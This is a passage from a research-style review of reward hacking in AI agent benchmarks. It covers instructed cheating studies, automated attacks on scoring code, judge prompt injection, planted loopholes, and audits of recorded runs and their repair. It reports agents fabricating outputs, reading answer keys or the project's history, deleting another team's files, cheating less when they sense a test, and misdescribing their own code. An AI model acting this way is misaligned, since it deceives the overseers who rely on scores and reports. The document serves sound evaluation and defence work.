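Coding agents can look for errors that the designer hasn't imagined. The tester gives an agent the task and tells it to pass the checks without doing the work. Most published experience comes from command-line tasks. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) ran over 40,000 such attempts on 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks. They then attacked 395 promising tasks more thoroughly and confirmed that 331 were hackable.

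One dataset contains 3,632 successful hacks by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, in overlapping categories. In 2,243 of them, the solution passed the tests but contained no real logic. In 1,071, the agent fabricated the expected output, and in 529 it read the checker's code or an answer key. In office tasks, a claim with blank receipts is equivalent to a solution without logic, and a simpler test could have caught it. Testing a checker on near-miss states can't reveal that an answer key is within the agent's reach, because an agent that uses the key produces a final state that looks correct.

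Zhong and colleagues report that agents could cheat on 323 of 1,968 tasks, or 16%, with only the task description and no access to the checker's code. Their total counts 108 tasks twice because some of the five benchmarks overlap. Counting each task once leaves 1,860 tasks and raises the share to 17.4%. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report 409 tasks, or 22%.

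All three papers report the same 3,632 hacks, so their task counts probably differ because of how the researchers matched or confirmed the tasks. The difference is largest for Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Zhong and colleagues count 13 of 89 tasks as hackable and Zeng and colleagues count 47. The overall share of hackable tasks is therefore roughly a fifth, but the share for any single benchmark is much less certain.

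An agent told to cheat sometimes passes the checks by solving the task properly. Of the 4,848 attempts that passed, a model judge classed 75% as hacks and the rest as legitimate solutions. Zhong and colleagues manually inspected the first 49 tasks with a reported hack and found no false alarms. Without the judge's classification, a tester would blame the checker whenever an agent ignored its instructions and did the work.

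### BenchJack and flaws in the scoring software

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, an automated attacker that searches a whole benchmark for flaws. Its coding agent maps how the benchmark runs and scores tasks, searches the code for known kinds of flaw, and then builds and tries an attack. BenchJack can read all of the benchmark's code, but the finished attack may use only information and actions available to an ordinary agent during an evaluation.

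They tested ten popular benchmarks and found 219 flaws in eight classes:

| Class of flaw | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the checker share an environment, so the agent can interfere with the check |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution |
| Remote code execution | The checker runs code or data that the agent controls |
| Prompt injection | Text in the agent's output influences a model judge |
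| Weak string matching | The right keywords are enough to pass |
| Evaluation logic gaps | The checker tests something easier than the task requires |
| Trusting untrusted output | The checker relies on a result that the agent could have altered |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has more access than the task needs |

OSWorld 2.0's walking-route example and the three-file rule for receipts are both gaps in evaluation logic. But BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving a single task, mainly by exploiting flaws in the shared scoring software. On the first OSWorld, the major flaw was that scoring relied on output the agent could alter. An agent that can falsify the results doesn't need to satisfy any checkpoint, so a benchmark could pass every near-miss test and still be released with this flaw.

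Wang and colleagues also had a second coding agent repair the flaws. One round of repairs stopped almost all the original attacks, but when BenchJack searched again, its success was down by more than half on only four benchmarks. These four already separated the agent from the checker better than the others did. Further rounds cut the share of hackable tasks on the four from near 100% to under 10%, and to zero on OSWorld and WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks. BenchJack found no further attacks on those two, but some may still exist.

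To reduce this dependence on a single attacker, Zhong and colleagues also tested their repaired checkers with attacks from outside the *hacker-fixer loop* that produced the repairs. In this loop, one agent attacks a checker, another repairs it, and a third confirms that legitimate solutions still pass. For KernelBench, they collected 15 attack strategies from public reports and had Gemini 3.1 Pro make 133 attempts to use them. The repair reduced the success rate from 62% to 0%, but the checker needed further changes before it accepted honest solutions again. They tested only one task because the tasks in that part of KernelBench share a checker. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, whose tests vary much more, the success rate of known attacks fell only from 50% to 39%.

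### How much the attacker knows

The result of an adversarial test depends heavily on what the attacker can see. On one KernelBench task, an agent that could read the checker noticed that it could raise its score by slowing down the reference program, because the score divides the reference's running time by the submission's. Agents with access to the checker's code successfully used this idea twice, while none of 49 attempts without that access found it.

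Zeng and colleagues measured how much reading the checker helps an attacker on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. After repeated repairs, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 12.1% of attacks when it couldn't read the checker and 63.1% when it could. A designer who tests only with attackers that can't read the checker may therefore miss its flaws and conclude that it is sound. This matters for OSWorld 2.0 because its developers released the tasks publicly and its agents can browse the open web.

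Stronger attackers also find more exploits. Before the repairs, Opus 5 cheated successfully on 87.3% of the 102 tasks within three attempts, even without the checker's code. The older models in *Terminal Wrench* succeeded on a much smaller share of tasks, despite having many more attempts at each. The task sets differ, so the comparison is rough, but designers should probably treat the 16% to 22% range as out of date for newer agents. They should also retest benchmarks that passed an adversarial test last year.

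Some evidence suggests that thorough testing before release helps prevent cheating from earning rewards. In addition to the do-nothing run, Desai and colleagues had an adversarial agent search each SWE-Marathon task for ways to cheat, and they revised any task where it succeeded. In 1,300 later attempts by ordinary agents, they found 132 submissions that contained a clear bypass of the checks, and none earned a reward. Their audit could miss a hack that left no trace, so some hacks may have succeeded.

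Instructed attacks are weak evidence of how often agents cheat without being told to. *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, excludes its instructed attacks from the later audit of ordinary attempts.

### Planting a loophole

*Hack-verifiable environments* measure how often an agent uses a loophole without being told to. The designer plants the loophole, and a program records every use of it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) defines each planted hack as a function h(o, a), which equals 1 if action a after observation o uses the loophole and 0 otherwise. An attempt counts as hacking if h equals 1 at any step, so no judge has to interpret the agent's behaviour.

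Researchers planted loopholes in text games, such as a file containing the answer or a bug in the program that enforces the rules. Twelve models used a loophole in 17.2% of attempts on average. The rate varied from 3.8% for secretly changing an opponent's instructions to 34.8% for exploiting a bug, so an agent's overall cheating rate would depend on which loopholes the designer chose.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, extended the method to 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. They put the solution and the tests in a folder named "admin" and logged every access to them. Prompts made a large difference:

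| Prompt | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task prompt | 34.5% | 47.7% |
| General warning not to use vulnerabilities | 15.9% | 59.8% |
| Explicit ban on reading the folder | 0% | 16.3% |

These rates measure agents' behavior much more than the quality of the checkers. The designer already knows about the planted loophole, and the task's original checker is unchanged. If an agent exploits a different flaw in that checker, the log records no hack. The rates are therefore a lower bound on cheating, and a low rate doesn't show that the benchmark's own checks are sound.

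The agent's intent is also unclear from the log. A note in the folder explains what the files are for but doesn't forbid reading them. In one attempt with the ordinary prompt, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it. The method counts this as a hack, although many users would see it as an honest report of a shortcut that nobody had forbidden.

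### Whole tasks and single checkpoints

Most of these studies counted only whole-task passes:

| Study | Test | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Empty responses | Whole-task passes |
| Desai and colleagues | Do-nothing runs and instructed attacks | Whole-task passes |
| Bercovich and colleagues | Instructed attacks | Whole-task passes |
| Zhong and colleagues | Instructed attacks | Whole-task passes |
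| Zeng and colleagues | Instructed attacks | Whole-task passes |
| Wang and colleagues | Automated attacks on benchmarks | Whole-task passes |
| Liu and colleagues | Empty, corrupt and reference outputs | Partial score of each task |
| Tang and colleagues | Damaged outputs | Points lost at single checkpoints |

A study that counts only whole-task passes treats an agent as an unsuccessful attacker if it gets 30 points for blank receipts and then fails the task. A partial-credit benchmark could therefore have no hackable tasks by that measure and still award unearned points on many tasks. A study that counts unearned points is less likely to miss whole-task hacks, since a flaw that lets an agent pass the whole task also gives it every checkpoint.

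OSWorld 2.0's audits come closer to what is needed, because they look for any unearned credit, including credit gained through files, browser storage and project metadata, and coding agents write some of the tests. But Yuan and colleagues don't report how many checkpoints failed, so readers can't compare the result with the rates for whole tasks.

A designer could make the attacks more precise by having the agent target one checkpoint at a time. An attack succeeds if the checker awards the points when the requirement is unmet. With three attempts per checkpoint, OSWorld 2.0 would need about 8,800 attempts. At $72 for a full attempt, these would cost at most roughly $640,000, although many attacks would be much shorter. Designers can save most of that money by running the do-nothing, trivial-act and near-miss tests first, then attacking only the checkpoints with the largest weights.

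## Auditing recorded runs and repairing the checks

Tests before release find only the flaws that attackers can find at the time. Later agents may discover new ways to cheat, or use ones that earlier agents ignored. Luo and colleagues found that two newer models cheated on many more tasks than older models did on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents fix bugs and add features in real software projects. They compared Claude Opus 4.7 with the newer Claude Fable 5 on 49 tasks that both had passed. Both models cheated on 11 of these tasks, Opus 4.7 alone cheated on one, and Fable 5 alone cheated on 25. On 104 tasks that both GPT-5.1 Codex and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol had passed, GPT-5.1 Codex alone cheated on one and GPT-5.6 Sol alone cheated on 70.

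To notice such changes, a designer has to keep examining the recorded runs of new agents. Wang and colleagues, who built the automated attacker BenchJack, object that this comes too late, because a flaw can stay hidden until an agent exploits it. By then, developers may have published inflated scores or used them to choose a model. Luo and colleagues reply that scanning a benchmark finds possible exploits, but only recorded runs show which ones agents used, and therefore which scores are wrong.

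Scanning a benchmark for flaws and auditing recorded runs can each provide information that the other misses. BenchJack found 219 flaws, but its scan didn't measure how many points any real model gained from them. An audit of runs can measure that, but a clean result shows only that the audited agents didn't use a flaw. On SWE-bench Pro, many agents read the official fix in the project's stored history. A scan before release could have found that flaw.

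### From a recorded run to a label

Luo and colleagues audited 3,810 passing trajectories in 29 cohorts, each consisting of one model's runs on one benchmark. They covered five benchmarks, and each trajectory went through up to four steps:

1. An ordinary program scans the trajectory for signs of known exploits, such as commands that read the project's history, contact with outside websites, or use of files that affect the grading. If the agent read the history, the program compares what it saw with what it submitted.
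2. A language model reads the trajectory, the scan's results, the checker's output and the submission. It labels the pass as legitimate, unearned or a violation, using the three-part test of mechanism, intent and relevance to the grade.
3. A second model challenges this label. If the first model accepted the pass, the second looks for a violation without seeing the first verdict. If the first model rejected the pass, the second sees its verdict and reasons, and tests whether the evidence supports them.
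4. If the two models disagree, a different model decides.

Disagreements changed the label in 7.9% of cases. The first model reads every pass, even when the scan finds nothing, so it can catch exploits the scan misses.

In one trajectory, GPT-5.6 had to write a module for managing users on network equipment. It listed the project's history, found the change that had originally solved the task, and opened it. Its submission was almost a line-for-line copy. The scanning program found that 78% of the names in the code overlapped and the text was 45% similar. Neither figure would prove copying by itself, since two honest solutions to the same task often share names, but the command that opened the official solution makes the case much stronger.

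### How reliable the labels are

To check the pipeline, Luo and colleagues used the 39 passes that two of them had labelled independently. The two agreed on 34 (87.2%) about whether the pass was legitimate. However, two people can agree often by chance if most cases fall into one category. The statistic kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was only 0.25, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 83% of the runs. With three labels, agreement fell to 79.5%, but kappa rose to 0.54. A version of the statistic that treats the categories as equally common gives 0.74 for two labels and 0.69 for three.

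The pipeline matched the human label on all 31 runs where the researchers agreed on one of the three labels. These were probably the easier runs, and even for them, a perfect result on 31 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 9%. The other eight runs had no agreed label, so the measured rate of cheating would depend partly on whether the pipeline follows the harsher or the more lenient researcher.

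### Violation rates on SWE-bench Pro

Luo and colleagues compared models from the same developer on tasks that all of those models had passed, although the sets for the newest models are somewhat smaller. They counted a task as a violation if any passing attempt at it was a violation.

| Model | Tasks with a violation | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 of 49 | 24% | 15–38% |
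| Claude Fable 5 | 36 of 49 | 73% | 60–84% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4 of 36 | 11% | 4–25% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 2 of 104 | 2% | 1–7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71 of 104 | 68% | 59–76% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 96 | 0% | 0–4% |

Rates this high occurred only on SWE-bench Pro, and no model had a violation rate above 13% on the other four benchmarks. Most of the recent fall came from agents using reference solutions and other hidden answers less often. Across all five benchmarks, such violations fell from 33 for Fable 5 to 7 for Fable 5.1, and from 84 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 1 for GPT-6 Astra.

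Luo and colleagues describe the rise and fall as a pattern in these runs, not a property of the models. They used stored runs and didn't equalise the conditions, so some agents may have had access to the project's history or the internet while others didn't. They therefore don't attribute the fall to better alignment. The agents also ran in different software, and Opus 4.7 had three attempts per task while Fable 5 had one. More attempts mean more chances for a violation to be recorded, so the extra attempts would make the rise from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 look smaller than it was.

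Part of the fall in the violation rate comes from which tasks are counted. If a model stops cheating on a task and then fails it, the task drops out of the calculation. On the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed, Fable 5 had a violation rate of 67%, not 73%, so this selection explains only about 7 points of the 62-point fall.

The increase also looks smaller if the count includes every unearned pass. Luo and colleagues call the share of passes that are unearned the *integrity gap*. GPT-5.1 Codex had violations on only two tasks, but the pipeline labelled its passes on another 29 as unearned, although it did not find enough evidence of deliberate cheating. This gave it an integrity gap of 30%, compared with 70% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting only violations would make the older model's score look almost entirely sound.

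Removing the unearned passes can reverse the order of two models. These figures cover all the sampled tasks, including those that the other models failed:

| Model | Tasks passed | Tasks passed with no unearned label |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 74% | 19% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 30% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92% | 88% |

Both newer models look worse than their predecessors on the original scores, but better in the last column. The last column probably understates what the older models could do, since they might have solved some of the tasks honestly if they had not had access to the answers. The sample may also favour tasks the older models had passed, since GPT-5.1 Codex passed all 104 of its tasks.

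### Runs that earned only part of the credit

This audit covers only runs that received full credit, so on a partial-credit benchmark it would leave out much of the score. In Claude Opus 5's best entry on the OSWorld 2.0 leaderboard, completed tasks contribute 44.33 points to a partial score of 77.67%. The other 33.34 points, or 43% of the model's credit, come from runs the audit would not examine. For Claude Opus 4.8 in the original paper, the unexamined share is 62%.

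Audits of failed runs show that agents often cheat without passing. In the SWE-Marathon audit by Desai and colleagues, a model judge gave every attempt, passed or failed, a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 meant that the agent had taken a first step towards an exploit, such as probing the checker, and 0.85 meant that the submitted work contained a deliberate bypass. Of all attempts, 13.8% scored at least 0.3 and 10.2% scored at least 0.85. None of the bypasses earned a reward, so an audit of only passing runs would have missed them all.

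Submissions also contained a bypass far more often in attempts by GPT-5.5 (26.0%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (22.0%) than in those by Claude Opus 4.7 (0.5%). SWE-Marathon gives no reward for partial success, but some of these bypasses might have earned points on a benchmark that does.

An audit of partial credit has to label individual checkpoints instead of whole runs. Let wᵢ be the weight of checkpoint i, let cᵢ be 1 if the checker gave credit for it, and let uᵢ be 1 if the audit finds that credit unearned. The corrected partial score is then

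audited score = (w₁c₁(1 − u₁) + … + wₙcₙ(1 − uₙ)) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

Suppose an agent attaches blank receipts to the original version of the expense claim, fills in the rest correctly and never submits it. The checkers award 70 points, 20 of them unearned, so the audited score is 50%. An auditor who examined only full passes would miss the unearned points in this run.

To apply the formula, the auditor needs the result of every checkpoint and the value that the checker read, such as the names and contents of the attached files, so the benchmark has to store these along with the trajectory and the total score. The auditor also needs a description of the work that each checkpoint stands for, since a judge given only the rule "three files attached" would agree with the checker. A log of changes to the environment would show which action satisfied each checkpoint, so the judge could start with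 that part of the run.

The audit could be extensive, because an agent with a partial score of 78% on OSWorld 2.0 receives credit for roughly 2,300 checkpoints if their weights are similar. An auditor could start with the largest weights and with suspicious combinations, such as credit for submitting a claim whose amounts are all wrong. The auditor would still need to check a random sample of the remaining credits to estimate how much unearned credit the targeted search misses. Correcting for wrongly denied credit as well would require an audit of the checkpoints that received no credit.

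### Hidden tests, file monitoring and judges

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared three ways to detect cheating with less effort, using 154 hard programming problems. Each agent could read and edit the visible tests, which made cheating easy. The three methods were holding back up to ten tests per problem, monitoring the test files for changes, and having language models judge the final program. People then reviewed the suspicious cases.

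Hidden tests are meant to catch programs written to match the visible answers, which should fail on new tests. Across three commercial coding agents, 14 submissions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven were reward hacks, three used shortcuts that worked only for some inputs, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. However, three of Claude Code's shortcuts passed every hidden test.

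The researchers learned little about cheating from file monitoring. Gemini deleted the test script several times, but always after writing a correct solution, apparently to tidy up. In the one case where it changed the script, its solution was also correct.

Model judges did best. On the problems with clear requirements, GPT-5 caught every known hack and wrongly flagged one submission. But the researchers had only 12 confirmed cases, and they checked only some of the unflagged submissions and assumed the rest were honest. The task was also easy, since the judges read only one short program at a time. Two of Claude Code's three attempts to hard-code answers on these problems failed the visible tests, so Gabor and colleagues warn against auditing only full passes.

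Long trajectories are much harder. 杨 (2026), in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, reports on HackBench, a set of 169 trajectories from agents doing machine-learning research, which Meta released in October. The median trajectory has over a million characters. Trajectories contain 264 commands on average, but the median number of cheating commands is one. Of the hacks, 41 occurred naturally and the researchers inserted 128, changing later outputs so that the records stayed consistent. A judge has to identify the exact commands involved, and its score is

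F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged commands that were cheating, and recall is the share of cheating commands that the judge flagged. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Claude Opus 5 had the best F1, 64.88 out of 100, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder with 61.47. None of the other six models reached 53.

This test is stricter than deciding whether a run contains cheating, because a judge that flags a run but points to the wrong command gets no credit. Finding the exact command matters for auditing partial credit, since the auditor has to decide which checkpoints to correct. All 169 trajectories contain a hack, so the results don't measure how often a judge would flag a run without one.

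Cheaper detectors can reduce the number of runs a large model has to read. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a small model on the trajectories from *Terminal Wrench*. When allowed to flag 5% of honest runs, it detected 83% of the hacks, compared with 71% for a model judge, and it cost about one ten-thousandth as much. It relies partly on the agent's written reasoning, which is a weakness if the agent writes little or describes its work misleadingly.

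When cheating is rare, most flagged runs can be honest even if the false-alarm rate is only 5%. If 100 of 1,000 runs were hacks, this detector would flag about 83 of them and 45 honest runs. If only 10 were hacks, it would flag about 8 of them and 50 honest runs. The detector is therefore more useful for choosing which runs to examine than for changing scores automatically.

The mix of cases in a test set matters for the same reason. In Harbor's *rewardhackbench*, only 154 of the 1,000 trajectories are clean, so a judge that flagged everything would be right about 85% of the time. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) provides another test set, with 517 trajectories and 54 categories of exploit. Here the judge compares trajectories instead of assessing each one separately. A benchmark auditor could similarly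 compare a suspicious run with other attempts at the same task.

Auditors could also use planted loopholes, such as those of Roth and colleagues, to test an audit. They could count how many of the logged uses of these loopholes the model judges find, and they would not need human labels to do so.

### Cheating rates in the newest models

The rates on SWE-bench Pro cover models only up to Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and both developers have since released newer ones. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan published results for 20 models on its reward-hacking test. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports further results from the same test.

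| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. Their earlier models cheated more often in a different test. According to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), AISI reported in July that five models from the two companies attempted to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of security tests. These rates aren't directly comparable because the tasks and definitions differ. Gray Swan's definition covers more than exploiting a score. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free space in a shared file store and deleted 9,100 MB that another team was still using.

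A low rate may also be partly due to the agent recognising that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) took a task on which Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated and added one line to the prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

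On peralice's own unfinished benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, but Gray Swan found the same rate for both models. These rates therefore depend heavily on the scenarios and cannot replace an audit of the benchmark whose scores are in question.

In the same work, peralice at first took several of Fable 5.2's flagged runs for false alarms because the agent's account of its solution seemed honest. On closer inspection, the numbers in the code differed from those the agent had described, and the difference changed what the solution did. An auditor who read only the agent's explanation would have cleared these runs.

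### Closing the route and the channel

Once an audit confirms a problem, designers can use its label to help choose the repair. If agents copied a hidden answer, the designers need to change the environment so agents can't access the answer. If a checker accepted incomplete work, they need to change the checker.

For hidden answers, Luo and colleagues distinguish the *channel* (the protected information the agent can reach) from the *route* (the command or address it used). They look for the smallest change that closes the channel, to avoid altering the task itself. They then rebuild the task, replay the recorded exploit, and confirm that the reference solution and other honest solutions still receive full credit. Finally, agents attempt the repaired task again, and the original audit pipeline examines any new passes. If the exploit no longer works but no agent passes honestly, the researchers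 report the task as sealed but not yet validated for reuse.

They followed three cases through the whole process. In one SWE-bench Pro task, the agent had copied the official fix from the project's history. A configuration field also named the change that contained the fix, but the evaluation software never used that field, so editing it would have had no effect. The repair had to remove the fix from the history inside the environment that agents use. Afterwards, the recorded command failed, and new attempts produced legitimate passes.

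A task from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, required agents to reconstruct a description of an industrial robot from its 3D parts. Three models instead downloaded an existing description, each from a different website. Blocking only those websites would have left others available, so the repair cut off all outside network access. Each model then made three new attempts, and only one of the nine passed. In that attempt, Fable 5 derived the position of every joint from the shapes of the parts, and its result matched the reference on all 11 joints.

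Three of the failed attempts at the repaired robot task scored between 0.93 and 0.97 on the evaluator's scale, even though pass/fail scoring makes the task look almost impossible. Partial scores can therefore help designers tell whether a repair has made a task unsolvable or only removed an easy way to finish it.

In the third case, replay made an inadequate repair appear to work. An agent had opened a protected change in the project's history, and an early repair blocked the command it used, so the recorded exploit failed on replay. But a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the environment, and an agent read it in one of seven new attempts. After the researchers removed the copy, they ran another round with two models. One attempt passed legitimately, and no agent reached the protected material.

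A few fresh attempts can easily miss a remaining route. If one attempt in seven would use it, the chance that k attempts all miss it is (6/7)ᵏ, which is 63% for three attempts and 29% for eight. It takes 20 attempts to bring that chance below 5%. Luo and colleagues therefore limit their claim to the agents and number of attempts they tested. Three tasks from two benchmarks are enough to show that replay can fail as a test, but too few to estimate how often it does.

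### Keeping credit for honest work

A repair can also make a checker too strict. Suppose a designer responds to blank receipts by requiring the file's text to contain the amount. This rejects blank PDFs, but also a photograph of a genuine receipt. Running the reference solution won't reveal the error if all its receipts are PDFs with readable text. The repaired KernelBench checker had a similar problem at first.

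On a benchmark with final-state scoring, designers can test for this without new agent runs if they have saved the final states of earlier attempts. They run the old and new versions of the checker on all of these states and look at every checkpoint whose result changes. Credit should disappear where the audit found it unearned and stay everywhere else. This test covers only the solutions that earlier agents produced.

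Designers can apply a similar test to each new checkpoint. In ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, agents rebuild a program they can run but not read, and their score is the share of tests passed. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, the designers accepted a test only if it passed on the original program and failed on a dummy one. Vetto built 50 new tasks of the same kind with additional controls, including one for duplicate tests. Duplicates matter for partial credit because three tests of the same behaviour give it three times the weight.

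Checks that reject correct work may also encourage cheating. Nine of the problems in *EvilGenie* had tests that accepted only one of several correct outputs or contradicted the instructions. OpenAI's Codex hard-coded answers on four of these nine, but on only one of the other 145. Some of the nine were almost impossible to pass without cheating. The sample is small, but it suggests that a designer who makes a check stricter to stop one exploit could encourage another if the new check rejects correct work.

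### Versions of a benchmark

After a repair, the same attempt may receive a different score, so old and new results no longer belong in one ranking. Designers can freeze and number each release, then publish that number with every score. The SWE-bench Pro rates above, for instance, apply to version 1.0. Version 1.1 includes environments from which the designers have removed the official fixes.

CVE-Bench, the security benchmark whose flaws had inflated agents' results, is now at version 2.0. A CVE-Bench score without a version number could come from the old checks or the new ones. OSWorld 2.0 also has frozen releases, but evaluators can still use different model judges on the same tasks.

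The cost of updating old scores depends on what changed. If the designers repaired only a checker and saved the final states, they can rescore past attempts without running the agents again. If they changed the environment, every agent has to repeat the affected tasks. A single run of Claude Opus 4.8 on all 108 tasks of OSWorld 2.0 would cost nearly $7,800, at about $72 per attempt. Designers may therefore prefer to release several repairs together, but until then they need to list the known faults so that readers can discount the affected scores.

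## Valid solutions that the checks reject

Before releasing the original OSWorld in April 2024, its developers spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks. Several institutions still reported about 300 problems over the next 15 months, according to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). Some of these were checkers that rejected correct solutions. Partial credit makes this error harder to notice because an agent wrongly denied one checkpoint loses only a few points, and its run looks like any other partial success.

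### Why checkers reject correct work

Some checkers reject correct answers because of harmless differences in wording or format. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2026) tested the official checkers of several benchmarks with solutions known to be correct. On MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, the checker rejected a correct paraphrase in 47 of 500 tasks. That checker is a language model judge, so replacing exact text comparison with a model doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

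An agent may also use a tool that the designer didn't think of. One OSWorld task was to set a custom background in the code editor VS Code. The built-in options couldn't do this, so the designers classed the task as infeasible. They had overlooked extensions, which can change the background.

An ambiguous instruction can have several right outcomes. Another OSWorld task asked the agent to join two CSV files but didn't mention their header rows. An agent could keep both headers, because the user asked for the files to be joined, or drop the second one to produce a single clean table. A checker that compares the output with only one of these versions will reject the other.

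Some scoring rules require a fixed order of steps. OSWorld-Pro's subgoal rule, for example, denies credit to an agent that saves a file and then corrects its title. Final-state scoring avoids this problem.

Agents can also fail a requirement that nobody told them about. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found five such tasks in BFCL, a benchmark that tests whether models call software functions correctly. The public rules and the answer key disagreed about when a call may leave out an argument that has a default value, so an agent that followed the public rules could lose credit.

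### Tasks that nobody can complete

A broken task is one that no agent can complete in the environment provided. One OSWorld task required the computer's battery percentage, but the virtual machine had no battery information. An agent that fails this task hasn't found the percentage, so its score isn't a false negative, and a more tolerant checker wouldn't help. The designers have to repair the environment or remove the task.

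Some tasks are impossible on purpose. *WebArena* (2023) includes a request for a shop's contact number when the shop's website doesn't give one. The checker should give the agent credit for reporting that it can't find the number. The VS Code task was meant to be impossible too, but it had a solution.

A task can also work on one computer and fail on another. Zhang and colleagues ran the reference solutions for 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0 in their own environment. The reference solution failed the tests on 22 tasks, the tests produced no result on ten, and one environment didn't build. They attributed these problems to their setup and excluded the tasks. Without this check, they could have blamed an agent for failures on half of the tasks.

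Some sources use "broken" more broadly. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes the flawed tasks as too strict, too vague or misleading. A task whose only flaw is being too strict still has valid solutions, so this 30% isn't comparable with a count of tasks that nobody can complete.

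### An audit of 150 failed runs

In July 2026, Dong and colleagues audited recorded runs from five benchmarks to find out how often a failing verdict was wrong. They took 93 runs from AgentRewardBench, a public collection of web-agent runs, and 57 from three agents' attempts at OSWorld-Verified, the repaired version of OSWorld. Every run had scored zero. A fixed random procedure spread the selection across agents and, for OSWorld, across applications. The original sample had 158 runs, but the results exclude eight that the researchers used to calibrate their labelling guide.

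GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet independently examined each run's reasoning, actions and screenshots. They labelled each run as a genuine failure, a false negative, a broken task or unclear, and gave a cause for each genuine failure. They disagreed about the label or the cause on 74 runs. Two groups of people then labelled these 74 runs and 30 on which the models had agreed, without seeing the models' labels or each other's. When the groups agreed, their label was final, and a majority vote settled the rest. The other 46 runs kept the models' label.

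| Benchmark | Runs | Genuine failures | False negatives | Broken tasks | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| **All** | **150** | **122** | **16** | **7** | **5** |

The failing verdict was wrong in 23 runs, or 15.3% of all runs (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). False negatives made up 10.7% (6.7% to 16.6%) and broken tasks 4.7% (2.3% to 9.3%). In one false negative, a WebArena agent correctly listed five book recommendations from a forum's top posts but was marked as failing. The broken AssistantBench tasks depended on the open web, where agents ran into search engines that didn't work and tests designed to block bots.

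False negatives made up 21.7% of the WebArena runs, 14.0% of the OSWorld runs and none of the WorkArena runs. WorkArena's checkers read specific records and fields in business software, which may leave less room for variation than a written answer. But the samples are too small to rank the benchmarks reliably. WebArena's five false negatives in 23 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 10% to 42%, and WorkArena's zero in 24 runs with a rate of up to about 14%.

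The measured error rate also depends on who labels the runs. On the 104 runs that people reviewed, Claude Sonnet called 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, GPT-5.5 and one human group each called 13.5% wrong, and the other human group called 20.2% wrong. These runs included every disagreement between the models, so they were probably harder than average. Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 false negatives instead of 14, and Claude Sonnet found 6 instead of 10, so an audit based only on text logs would probably miss many errors.

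Because the sample contained only runs with a score of zero, the audit doesn't measure false positives or the points that agents lost in runs with partial scores. Many attempts at OSWorld 2.0 tasks end with partial credit, so an audit with the same sampling rule would miss most of the relevant checkpoints. The 10.7% is a share of failed runs and would need to be converted to give the error in a benchmark's overall score.

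### How OSWorld and WebArena changed their checks

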